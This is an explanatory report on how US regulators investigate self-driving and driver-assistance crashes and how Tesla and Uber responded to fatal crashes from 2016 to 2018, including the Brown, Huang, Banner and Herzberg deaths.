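# How self-driving car companies responded when their systems behaved dangerously

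## How self-driving cars are tested, updated and investigated

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating, using data from cameras and often from radar and laser sensors. California, where much of the American work on these cars has taken place, first issued rules for testing them with a human at the wheel in 2014 and with nobody at the wheel in 2018. By June 2026, thirty-six companies held a state permit to test with a driver on board and six held one to test without, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In the year to November 2025, permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the state, nearly half of them driverless.

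Some of these cars are robotaxis that carry paying passengers. Many more cars are privately owned and have a driving feature that still needs the driver's attention. Cars under software control have injured and killed people, and each time the company behind the software has had to decide what to stop, what to tell the public and what to change.

### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, bases the legal definitions in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) on those levels. A Level 1 system helps with steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 system helps with both, while the human "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving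 task". A Level 3 car does all the driving in some circumstances, but a human must take over when it signals. A Level 4 car drives itself under certain conditions without needing a human to take over, and a Level 5 car can do so under all conditions.

The important distinction is between Level 2 systems, which assist a driver, and systems at Level 3 or above, which do the whole driving task within set conditions and are called automated driving systems (ADS). NHTSA also applies the ADS label to prototypes, even with a test driver behind the wheel, because the label depends on what the finished system is meant to do.

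This line also determines who gets the blame, at least at first. In a Level 2 car the human is the driver, so after a crash the manufacturer can say that the owner should have been watching the road. With an automated driving system, the company usually can't say that and has to explain what its software did. Courts decide legal liability separately, case by case. Even in a Level 2 car, the product can be defective when the driver was looking away. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing summary of an investigation into a Level 2 system, NHTSA wrote that such cars should have controls strong enough to keep their drivers engaged, and it blamed weak controls for "foreseeable misuse".

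The operating domain, which engineers call the "operational design domain", is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a company designs or allows a system to drive. A safety driver is someone the company pays to sit in a test car and take over when the system fails. Early ADS testing therefore looks much like Level 2 driving, except that an employee takes the owner's place. Both involve long stretches in which nothing happens.

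Once a car has no safety driver on board, people help it remotely over a data link. California distinguishes two kinds of remote work, according to the California State Assembly briefing. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a revised goal while the car continues to drive itself. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time. If the software cannot continue, it should bring the car to a safe stop, but a car that stays stopped in a traffic lane is also a hazard.

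An over-the-air update is new software that a company sends to its cars wirelessly, without a workshop visit. These updates let companies fix faults quickly, but they also make it easy to spread a regression, a fault that an update introduces into behaviour that previously worked.

### From crash report to recall

No federal agency approves driving software before a company puts it on the road, so for now federal regulators act only after something has gone wrong. NHTSA is still working on requirements for how automated cars should behave. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview for Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that officials wanted to finish them before the end of President Trump's term and would begin by asking for public comment. In the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda, NHTSA says it expects to settle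 eventually on objective, repeatable tests of driving competence.

It usually starts with a crash report. Since 2021 NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named manufacturers and operators (106 of them in May 2026) to report certain crashes in which an automated or Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The third amendment took effect in June 2025 and sets these duties:

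| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
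| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | Report by the 15th of the next month if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |
| No impact | No report | No report |

The time limit for reporting a crash starts when the company hears of it from any source, including a news story, even if the company hasn't checked the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

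The bottom row of the table shows a big gap in reporting. A car that contributes to no collision produces no report, even if it runs a red light or scares a cyclist into giving up riding on the road. Commenters asked NHTSA to add near-misses, fleet mileage and independent verification. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA rejected all three, mostly on grounds of burden and scope, and left the order unchanged. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, says follow-up investigations can add detail, and plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

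NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* shows another weakness in Level 2 reports. Most of the cars belong to private owners, and some send little data to the manufacturer, which may never learn that its system was on. A manufacturer with good telemetry can look worse than a rival simply because it knows about more of its crashes. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three items an outsider would most want: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the narrative of the crash.

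NHTSA receives far more consumer complaints than crash reports. Its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) put the complaints at more than 6,000 a month. Staff also review lawsuits, press reports and manufacturers' own filings. They rank a suspected defect by how badly it could hurt someone, whether a driver would get any warning, and how often it has occurred. If the evidence is strong enough, they open a preliminary evaluation. The investigator sends the manufacturer a letter demanding technical information and records of similar incidents, then judges whether the answers suggest an unreasonable risk.

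If a preliminary evaluation leaves doubt, NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis. Investigators can then send letters to rival manufacturers for comparison and run physical tests. The agency aims to finish a preliminary evaluation in eight months and an engineering analysis in 18, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. If both stages take that long, the case lasts more than two years, and the company may have replaced the software many times by then.

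Few cases reach a formal finding. NHTSA can order a recall, and the Justice Department can sue to enforce one, but manufacturers usually agree to a recall while still in talks with the agency. Most recalls involve no formal investigation. In 2019, NHTSA processed 966 recalls and opened 37 investigations.

A recall begins with a report, which the manufacturer must file within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about a safety defect. The report describes how and when the company found the defect, which vehicles have it, what the danger is and how the company will fix it. Despite the name, a recall for faulty software often doesn't require owners to return their cars, because the company can fix the defect with an over-the-air update. A robotaxi company may have updated its whole fleet before it files the report.

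A manufacturer can file a remedy that doesn't work, so NHTSA can investigate an ongoing or completed recall through a recall query, which it aims to finish within eight months. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), for example, describes a query that NHTSA opened because cars had crashed after receiving the remedy and its own preliminary tests of updated cars had raised concerns. The agency also wanted to know why the manufacturer had released related updates outside the recall.

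### The crash investigators and California's two permits

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, investigates selected crashes in depth, publishes its view of the causes and recommends changes to companies and regulators. It cannot order a recall or compel anyone to follow its recommendations, so its influence comes from the detail of its findings.

California has stronger powers, because a company needs permission from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run an automated car there. Under regulations the DMV adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum for ordinary cars as 50,000 test miles at each phase, plus a safety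 case, a structured argument that hardware, software and operations are safe.

Before April 2026 the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, which it did sparingly, according to the California State Assembly briefing. It can now cut a fleet's size, area or hours, bar it from certain roads or weather, or require a test driver in the car again. Companies must also report hard braking during testing and any driverless car that gets stuck in a traffic lane. These reports fill part of the gap left by the federal order. From July 2026 police can issue a notice of noncompliance when an automated car appears to break a traffic law, according to the law firm Covington's guide to the rules, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The company has 72 hours to respond, but the notice carries no set penalty.

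The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the taxi side of the business. A company with a DMV permit must also get a passenger-carrier permit from the CPUC before it takes riders. The commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) traces that power to its long-standing authority over hired cars. The CPUC also sets the conditions for charging fares, which its *Staff Review and Disposition* (2026) dates to a 2020 decision, and can inspect a carrier's records. In November 2024, its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* expanded what companies must report about incidents and stoppages.

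A Level 2 car needs neither permit, because California counts a vehicle as autonomous only if it can drive without a person's active control or monitoring. A feature that legally requires the owner to monitor the driving can therefore reach the state's roads without going through any of these stages.

### Release, observe, correct, widen

Incremental deployment means releasing a system in steps, watching how it behaves and correcting it along the way. A company puts a small number of cars on a few streets, perhaps only by day and in dry weather. It collects sensor logs and records of safety driver interventions, calls to remote assistants, complaints and crashes. It changes the software to correct problems, or narrows the operating domain until it can. Then it adds cars, cities, faster roads or more users, and repeats the process.

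The case for working this way is that no simulation or test track contains everything that happens on a street. But rare faults take a lot of driving to find. A fault that appears on average once in a million miles has about a 5% chance of appearing during 50,000 miles of testing. Most such faults will therefore first appear after the company has widened the release, around people who never agreed to take part. Somebody also has to recognise the fault. If a car drives smoothly past a hazard that its software never registered, the logs may not show anything wrong.

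### Four sources of danger

A self-driving car's behaviour is misaligned when the system works as built but pursues a goal or priority that its designers or the public would reject in that situation. Dangerous driving often has other causes, and the remedy depends on the cause.

Sometimes a self-driving car behaves dangerously because it misperceives its surroundings. At dusk, for example, it might classify a dark mattress in its lane as a shadow and drive into it. Better sensors or more training data may fix this kind of error, since the fault is in the car's perception and not in its priorities.

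A system can also perceive well but rank its priorities wrongly. Suppose a car detects a cyclist and predicts her path correctly, but passes within a few inches of her because its planning software puts too much weight on avoiding delay and too little on leaving space. Nobody at the company intended this. If the software learned to drive from examples, engineers may never have written those priorities into the code, which makes the problem harder to find by reading it.

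A self-driving car can also be dangerous when it works as designed, because the designers made a bad choice. For example, engineers might program cars to creep forward after ten seconds so they don't get stuck at busy crossings, and one might then hit a man with a walking frame. An update can fix this in an afternoon, but only after someone with authority admits that the policy was a mistake.

Human supervisors predictably become less attentive after many uneventful trips. A driver might start answering messages after two hundred commutes without a problem, then look up a second too late when the lane markings shift. Telling drivers to pay attention is unlikely to prevent this, because they have learned from experience that they don't need to.

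The badly ranked priority and the bad choice count as misaligned behaviour, but the unseen mattress and the distracted driver do not. A real crash can involve several of these problems at once. A company may also have reasons to prefer one description over another, since it is easier to announce that a sensor missed something than that the car did what the company had told it to do.

### Five questions for every company

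Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo follow, with several smaller cases. The same questions apply to each of them:

1. Who found the danger? It may have been the company's own monitoring, or it may have been a regulator, a reporter or the person under the car.
2. Who stopped what, and how fast? Grounding a fleet, leaving one type of road and sending an update while the cars keep driving are very different responses.
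3. What did the company disclose, to whom, and did it leave anything out?
4. Did development and expansion go on in the meantime?
5. Did the fix hold, or did the same behaviour come back after the company had declared it solved?

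## Tesla's first fatal Autopilot crashes, 2016 to 2019

Tesla sells a Level 2 system called Autopilot. It combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla released Autosteer to customers in an over-the-air software update in October 2015. In May 2016, a driver in Florida died while using it.

### Joshua Brown, May 2016

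Joshua Brown was driving a Model S along a four-lane highway near Williston on May 7, 2016, when an oncoming truck turned left across his path. Neither Brown nor the software braked, and the car went under the trailer at 74 mph and lost its roof. The truck driver should have given way, but both drivers may have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

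Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of Brown's 41-minute trip. It monitored drivers' attention by measuring the slight turning force that hands put on a steering wheel, and it detected Brown's hands for a total of 25 seconds. It showed him seven warnings, six of them followed by a chime, and he always responded before the second, louder chime. None of this was a malfunction, because at highway speeds the software allowed one to five minutes without hands before the first warning.

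Tesla's owner's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps, but the Williston highway had ordinary junctions. Tesla's software used map data on road types to limit Autopilot's speed, but not to restrict where it could run. It treated this highway as a "preferred" road, where the car could go up to 90 mph.

In a public statement on June 30, Tesla described a failure of perception, saying that neither Autopilot nor Brown had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. The NTSB described a design limit instead, finding that Tesla had not built the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. Tesla's account suggests a better camera as the remedy, while the NTSB's suggests keeping Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic.

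Tesla kept Autopilot running and sent the whole fleet an update that September. Above 45 mph, the first warning now came after two minutes without hands on the wheel, or three minutes if the car was following another. After three warnings, the car locked the driver out of Autosteer for an hour or until it was restarted. Under these rules, Brown would probably have lost Autosteer partway through his trip. Musk told reporters that the update, which also gave the radar a larger role, would probably have prevented Brown's death. A month later, Tesla announced that all its new cars would carry the hardware for full self-driving. Drivers could still switch Autopilot on wherever it could find adequate lane markings.

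### NHTSA's 40% figure

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in June 2016 and closed it on January 19, 2017. It surveyed a dozen manufacturers, none of which said its emergency braking could handle crossing traffic. It reported no defect and no incidents in which the systems "did not perform as designed", but Brown's crash had raised the possibility that the design itself was dangerous. NTSB complained in 2020 that NHTSA had described Tesla's hands-on warnings without evaluating whether they kept drivers attentive, and had never measured how many drivers were misusing Autopilot.

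The NHTSA document that closed the case also contained a statistic that Tesla quoted for years. In Tesla's data on 43,781 cars, the rate of crashes that set off an air bag fell by almost 40% after the cars received Autosteer, from 1.3 per million miles to 0.8. The comparison was between miles driven before and after a car received the software, whether or not the driver was using it.

Quality Control Systems, a small statistics consultancy, sued to get the underlying data and published a reanalysis in February 2019, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*. For most of the cars, the data did not show the mileage at which Autosteer was installed, and NHTSA had left out the miles it couldn't assign to either period. The missing miles were concentrated among cars with little recorded driving before Autosteer. Because a crash rate is crashes divided by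 miles, this inflated the "before" rate and produced the apparent improvement.

Only 5,714 cars had complete mileage for both periods. Among those, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The 40% fall therefore had no sound basis, though the rise doesn't show that Autosteer made cars more dangerous, since these cars were 13% of the fleet and may not have resembled the rest. In 2018, NHTSA had already called its own analysis a "cursory comparison" and said it had not assessed whether Autosteer was effective. Tesla later published its own crash rates, which have different problems.

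### What the NTSB asked for, and who answered

In September 2017 the NTSB made two recommendations to Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo:

1. Build in safeguards that limit the system to the conditions it was designed for.
2. Find a better way to sense whether the driver is engaged, and alert the driver who isn't.

The second recommendation came from the finding that a hand on the wheel is a poor indicator of where the driver is looking. Cadillac was already introducing a system that tracked the driver's head with a small camera.

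The five other carmakers described what they were doing or planned to do, and the NTSB rated their replies acceptable. Those ratings didn't show that the companies' safeguards had been tested, and several of the companies, like Tesla, relied on steering force to monitor drivers. Tesla never formally replied, though it did send investigators a diagram of its new warning times.

During a later investigation, Tesla argued that limits on the operating domain do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment", according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. It also argued that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive. But drivers tend to stop paying attention to a system that almost always works.

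Tesla could also have set tighter limits. European rules required a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, and Tesla told the NTSB that it designed its cars there to comply. In the United States, its cars let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for minutes before warning them. The NTSB had asked NHTSA to verify that manufacturers were restricting their systems to suitable roads, but NHTSA answered that it had no plans to develop a method for doing so.

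### Walter Huang, March 2018

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was commuting in a Model X on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018. An exit lane split off to the left ahead of him, leaving a widening wedge of pavement with a concrete barrier at its far end. About six seconds before the crash, Autosteer steered left into the wedge. Two seconds later, the cruise control lost track of the car it had been following and began accelerating from 62 mph towards the 75 mph Huang had set. The car hit the barrier at 71 mph. Huang had a game open on his phone and did not brake or steer.

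In Huang's crash, Autopilot itself created the danger, whereas at Williston it had failed to respond to one created by a truck driver. The NTSB blamed limits in the software that processed the camera images, along with Huang's distraction and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers. It also found that he would most likely have survived if California had repaired the barrier's crash cushion, which another car had crushed 11 days earlier.

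Huang knew about the problem. Four days before he died, he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's stored data showed two earlier swerves to the left, apparently near the same spot, and each time he had corrected the steering within two seconds. A company releasing software in steps would hope to catch near-misses like these, but the log held no location data, and a driver's corrections are easy to overlook unless someone is looking for them.

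When investigators asked Tesla for studies of how people behaved with Autopilot on, its lawyer replied that "we don't have any data analysis on user habits". The company relied on engineering experience, complaints, service visits and social media, which the lawyer called subjective and anecdotal. Tesla had several years of driving data by then, but had apparently not used it to study drivers' behavior, even though Autopilot relied on drivers for safety.

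A week after the crash, Tesla published a blog post saying that Huang had received several visual warnings and one audible one earlier in the drive, and that his hands had been off the wheel for the last six seconds. The post, which also cited the 40% figure, did not say how long before the crash the warnings came. The NTSB found that Autopilot had given no warnings in the final 15 minutes, although Huang's hands had come off the wheel several times for more than 10 seconds. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating at Time of Fatal Mountain View* (2018) recounts that in April, after Tesla had released details of the crash, the NTSB removed it from the investigation for breaking the agreement that governs participants. Tesla said it had withdrawn.

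Nine days before Huang's crash, Tesla released new software with revised image processing. It tried 13 times to send the update over the air to his car, but every attempt failed because of a poor connection. It is unknown whether the new version would have kept him in his lane. After his death, Tesla updated the image processing again, shortened the hands-off warnings and added another collision warning feature.

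### Jeremy Banner, March 2019

Before dawn on March 1, 2019, Jeremy Banner was driving his Model 3 to work in Delray Beach, Florida. A truck pulled out of a farm driveway without stopping and began to cross the highway. The car struck the trailer at 69 mph and passed underneath, killing Banner. As in the Williston crash, the car lost its roof, and neither the driver nor the software had braked.

Almost three years of updates had not prevented a second crash of the same kind, and the timings in the NTSB report help explain why. Banner switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before impact, and for the last 7.7 seconds the system did not detect his hands on the wheel. At 69 mph, Tesla's latest software waited about 25 seconds before giving a warning, long enough for the car to travel nearly half a mile. Even the European limit of 15 seconds would have been too long. Tesla had mostly shortened the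 delay before a warning, which helps with a driver like Brown who ignores the road for half an hour, but not with one who looks away just before a hazard appears.

The software could not deal with the truck either. Tesla told investigators that it had not designed its collision warning or emergency braking to handle crossing traffic or prevent crashes at high speed. Emergency braking required the camera and radar to detect the same object. The camera did not track the truck consistently, and its detections never matched the radar's. Tesla's cars still could not reliably recognize a trailer across the road, despite Musk's expectations for the 2016 update.

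The five miles around the crash site had 34 intersecting roads and driveways, so the highway was plainly outside the operating domain in Tesla's manual. Banner was still able to turn Autopilot on. The first of the NTSB's 2017 recommendations, if implemented, would have prevented that. Banner would then have been steering for himself when the truck pulled out, and the NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have seen it in time to react.

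The NTSB listed the truck driver's failure to yield and Banner's overreliance on Autopilot first among the causes, then added Tesla's failure to restrict the system and NHTSA's failure to check that manufacturers were restricting theirs. In February 2020, the NTSB downgraded Tesla's response to both recommendations to "unacceptable" and wrote that Tesla had built "a system designed to fail" by relying on constant attention from drivers. Tesla did not recall Autopilot over its controls on drivers until December 2023, after a second NHTSA investigation.

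### The Key Largo crash and the Benavides trial

Eight weeks after Banner's death, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, neither of whom had agreed to use Autopilot as Brown, Huang and Banner had.

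Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that the company had oversold Autopilot and let it run on roads it was not built for. Tesla argued that McGee had caused the crash. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he had admitted fault. Tesla also said that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the collision.

The two sides also fought over evidence. Within minutes of the crash, the car uploaded a package of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers, but Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have this data. *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs had recovered data from the car's computer, including signs that the upload had succeeded, and that Tesla then found the file on its own servers. Tesla said that it had handled the matter clumsily but had not hidden anything, which would mean it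 had failed to find its own record of a fatal crash. The NTSB had warned in 2017 that nobody could independently analyze or verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The jurors evidently accepted much of what Tesla said about McGee but did not think it excused the company.

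Tesla appealed. On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million. They argued that Florida law sets that cap and that larger awards discourage useful innovation. The appeal was still pending when the report appeared later that month.

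Tesla has settled many similar cases before trial. In September 2026 it settled one over the 2023 death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck on a California freeway with Autopilot on. Tesla had argued that he ignored its warnings. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and allowed the case to go to a jury, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). The terms are confidential.

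## Uber before and after the Tempe death, 2016 to 2020

Uber, the ride-hailing company, founded its Advanced Technologies Group in 2015 to develop self-driving cars. Unlike Tesla's Autopilot, which needed a supervising driver, Uber's system was meant to eventually drive without one. In the meantime, Uber paid safety drivers, whom it called vehicle operators, to sit in its test cars. On March 18, 2018, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was probably the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car.

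### The permit dispute and the red lights

On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a state testing permit. California's DMV ordered it to stop the same day, according to Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal* reported that the DMV's chief counsel, Brian Soublet, told Uber the launch would have been legal with a permit. Uber replied that it didn't need a permit because its cars could not yet drive continuously by themselves. California exempts Level 2 cars from its permit rules on similar grounds, but Uber was promoting its cars as self-driving.

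A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars and again invited the company to apply, according to CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (2016). Uber took its cars to Arizona instead.

By then a taxi's dashboard camera had filmed one of the Volvos running a red light in San Francisco. Uber blamed the human driver (Worland, 2016, *Uber's Self-Driving Car Ran a Red Light in San Francisco*). Two months later *The New York Times* obtained internal documents and spoke to two employees, who contradicted that account. The documents attributed the fault to the car's mapping software, which had failed to recognize six traffic lights, according to The Verge's *A self-driving Uber ran a red light last December* (2017).

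A California permit would have required Uber to report each time a driver took over from the software. The Drive argued that a permit would therefore have settled who was in control, but the reports wouldn't cover a case where a car ran a light and the driver didn't intervene. Uber didn't have to report takeovers in Arizona, where the governor's 2015 executive order let companies test without applying to the state's transportation department, as long as someone could direct the car when necessary.

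### One operator instead of two

By March 2018 Uber's Tempe center had 40 cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software drove only on routes Uber had mapped in advance.

Uber's self-driving cars originally carried two people each. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other noted anything unusual on a laptop. In the fall of 2017, Uber installed a tablet that made note-taking easier and began using one person per car to do both jobs. Uber told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it run more cars. Some employees had objected on safety grounds, according to a *New York Times* report that Fortune (2018) summarized. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people in each car.

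The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague in the car to object if they used a phone. Uber banned operators from using phones while driving and had a camera pointed at the driver in every car, but supervisors rarely watched the footage unless someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and with so few checks they probably missed others. Uber's policy was to fire people for this, but it fired nine of the 18 and retrained the rest.

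### The crash record and Robbie Miller's email

Between September 2016 and Herzberg's death, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind. In two others, the Uber car hit something. One struck a bent post at the edge of a bicycle lane, and the other struck a parked car after the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle. In the remaining two incidents, pedestrians vandalized stopped Uber cars.

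Nothing in that list clearly showed a danger to pedestrians. It may have contained signs of another problem, since a car that brakes for no obvious reason is likely to be hit from behind. The NTSB did not make that connection, but Uber was worried enough about needless braking to build a delay into its software.

On March 13, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, sent an 890-word email to the head of the self-driving division, other executives and company lawyers. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to Sherman's *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (2018). He added that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018).

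Damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents in February, but the 37 on Uber's list average about two a month. That list covered only cars in autonomous mode, so Miller may also have been counting damage done while people were driving.

Miller also complained that Uber had not properly investigated near misses, according to Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*. An incremental rollout depends on information from such investigations. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that he said some operators appeared to lack proper training or vetting, and that he proposed putting a second person back in every car.

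Executives could have restored the second operator almost immediately by taking some of the cars off the road, although five days was too little time to redesign the software. Miller left Uber that month. His email did not become public until December, when the technology news site The Information published it.

### The last six seconds

The car that hit Herzberg was a Volvo XC90 SUV on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. Rafaela Vasquez, its operator, had driven the loop 73 times in autonomous mode. At 9:58 p.m., after the software had been driving continuously for 19 minutes, the car came around a curve and out from under a highway overpass at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Herzberg had left the median and was crossing from left to right, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry, and street lights lit the area.

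The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The NTSB used their data to reconstruct how the software classified Herzberg and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | The car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
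| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; suppresses braking for one second |
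| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The car slowed by a few miles per hour on the approach, mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which switched the software off. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip. It detected an object in the road for more than five seconds, then responded as Uber had designed it to.

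### Why the software did not see her coming

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for objects of its class. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. But when an object's classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new.

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it erased the record of her movement. For a moment it had only one position for her, so it predicted that she would stay there. If a classification lasted long enough to build up a new record, the software still expected her to travel along the lane as a car or cyclist would, and it never predicted that she would cross the lane.

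The NTSB did not give Uber's reason for discarding the positions. Uber's engineers may have wanted to avoid predicting one object's path from another's positions. A changed classification can mean that the sensors have detected a different object, but it can also mean that the software cannot reliably classify the same object. In that case, the object's past positions are the most useful information the software has.

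The software might have failed even if it had recognized her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not programmed it to consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. It could predict such a crossing from a person's speed and direction, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, both there and elsewhere. It used motorized dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones.

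### Why the car did not brake

Uber worried about false alarms because early perception software makes many mistakes, and a test car that brakes hard for a hazard that isn't there can cause a crash. Uber's software therefore waited one second before braking in an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 0.7 g, or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but the car gave no warning that the second had begun.

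If the danger remained after the pause, the software calculated whether braking within Uber's limits could prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a collision.

Removing the pause would not have been enough to save Herzberg. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* puts the limit on how fast braking could build up at 5 meters per second cubed. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, but it identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The limits were also well below what the car could do. Police tests found it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Hard braking 1.2 seconds before impact might not have prevented the collision, but it would have made the impact slower.

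The Volvo had its own safety system, City Safety, which could warn a driver about a pedestrian and brake automatically. Uber had arranged with Volvo for the system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said that both systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber had solved both problems with Volvo's help by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash.

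Uber had replaced a working safety feature, Volvo's automatic braking, with experimental software that was worse at some of the same tasks. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the outcome. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

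### The operator's phone

These choices were easier to defend if an attentive person was ready to brake. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and one foot hovering over the brake pedal. Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward the center console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and the final glance began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before.

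Vasquez told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its log showed she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. Records from a streaming service showed a television program playing on her account throughout the trip. Investigators who visited the road at night found it much brighter than it looks in the car's video. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

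Streaming a program at the wheel is much more than a lapse in concentration, but the NTSB also treated Vasquez's behavior as a case of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine because it rarely fails. The agency had already seen this in drivers using Autopilot. On the first lap that night, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident.

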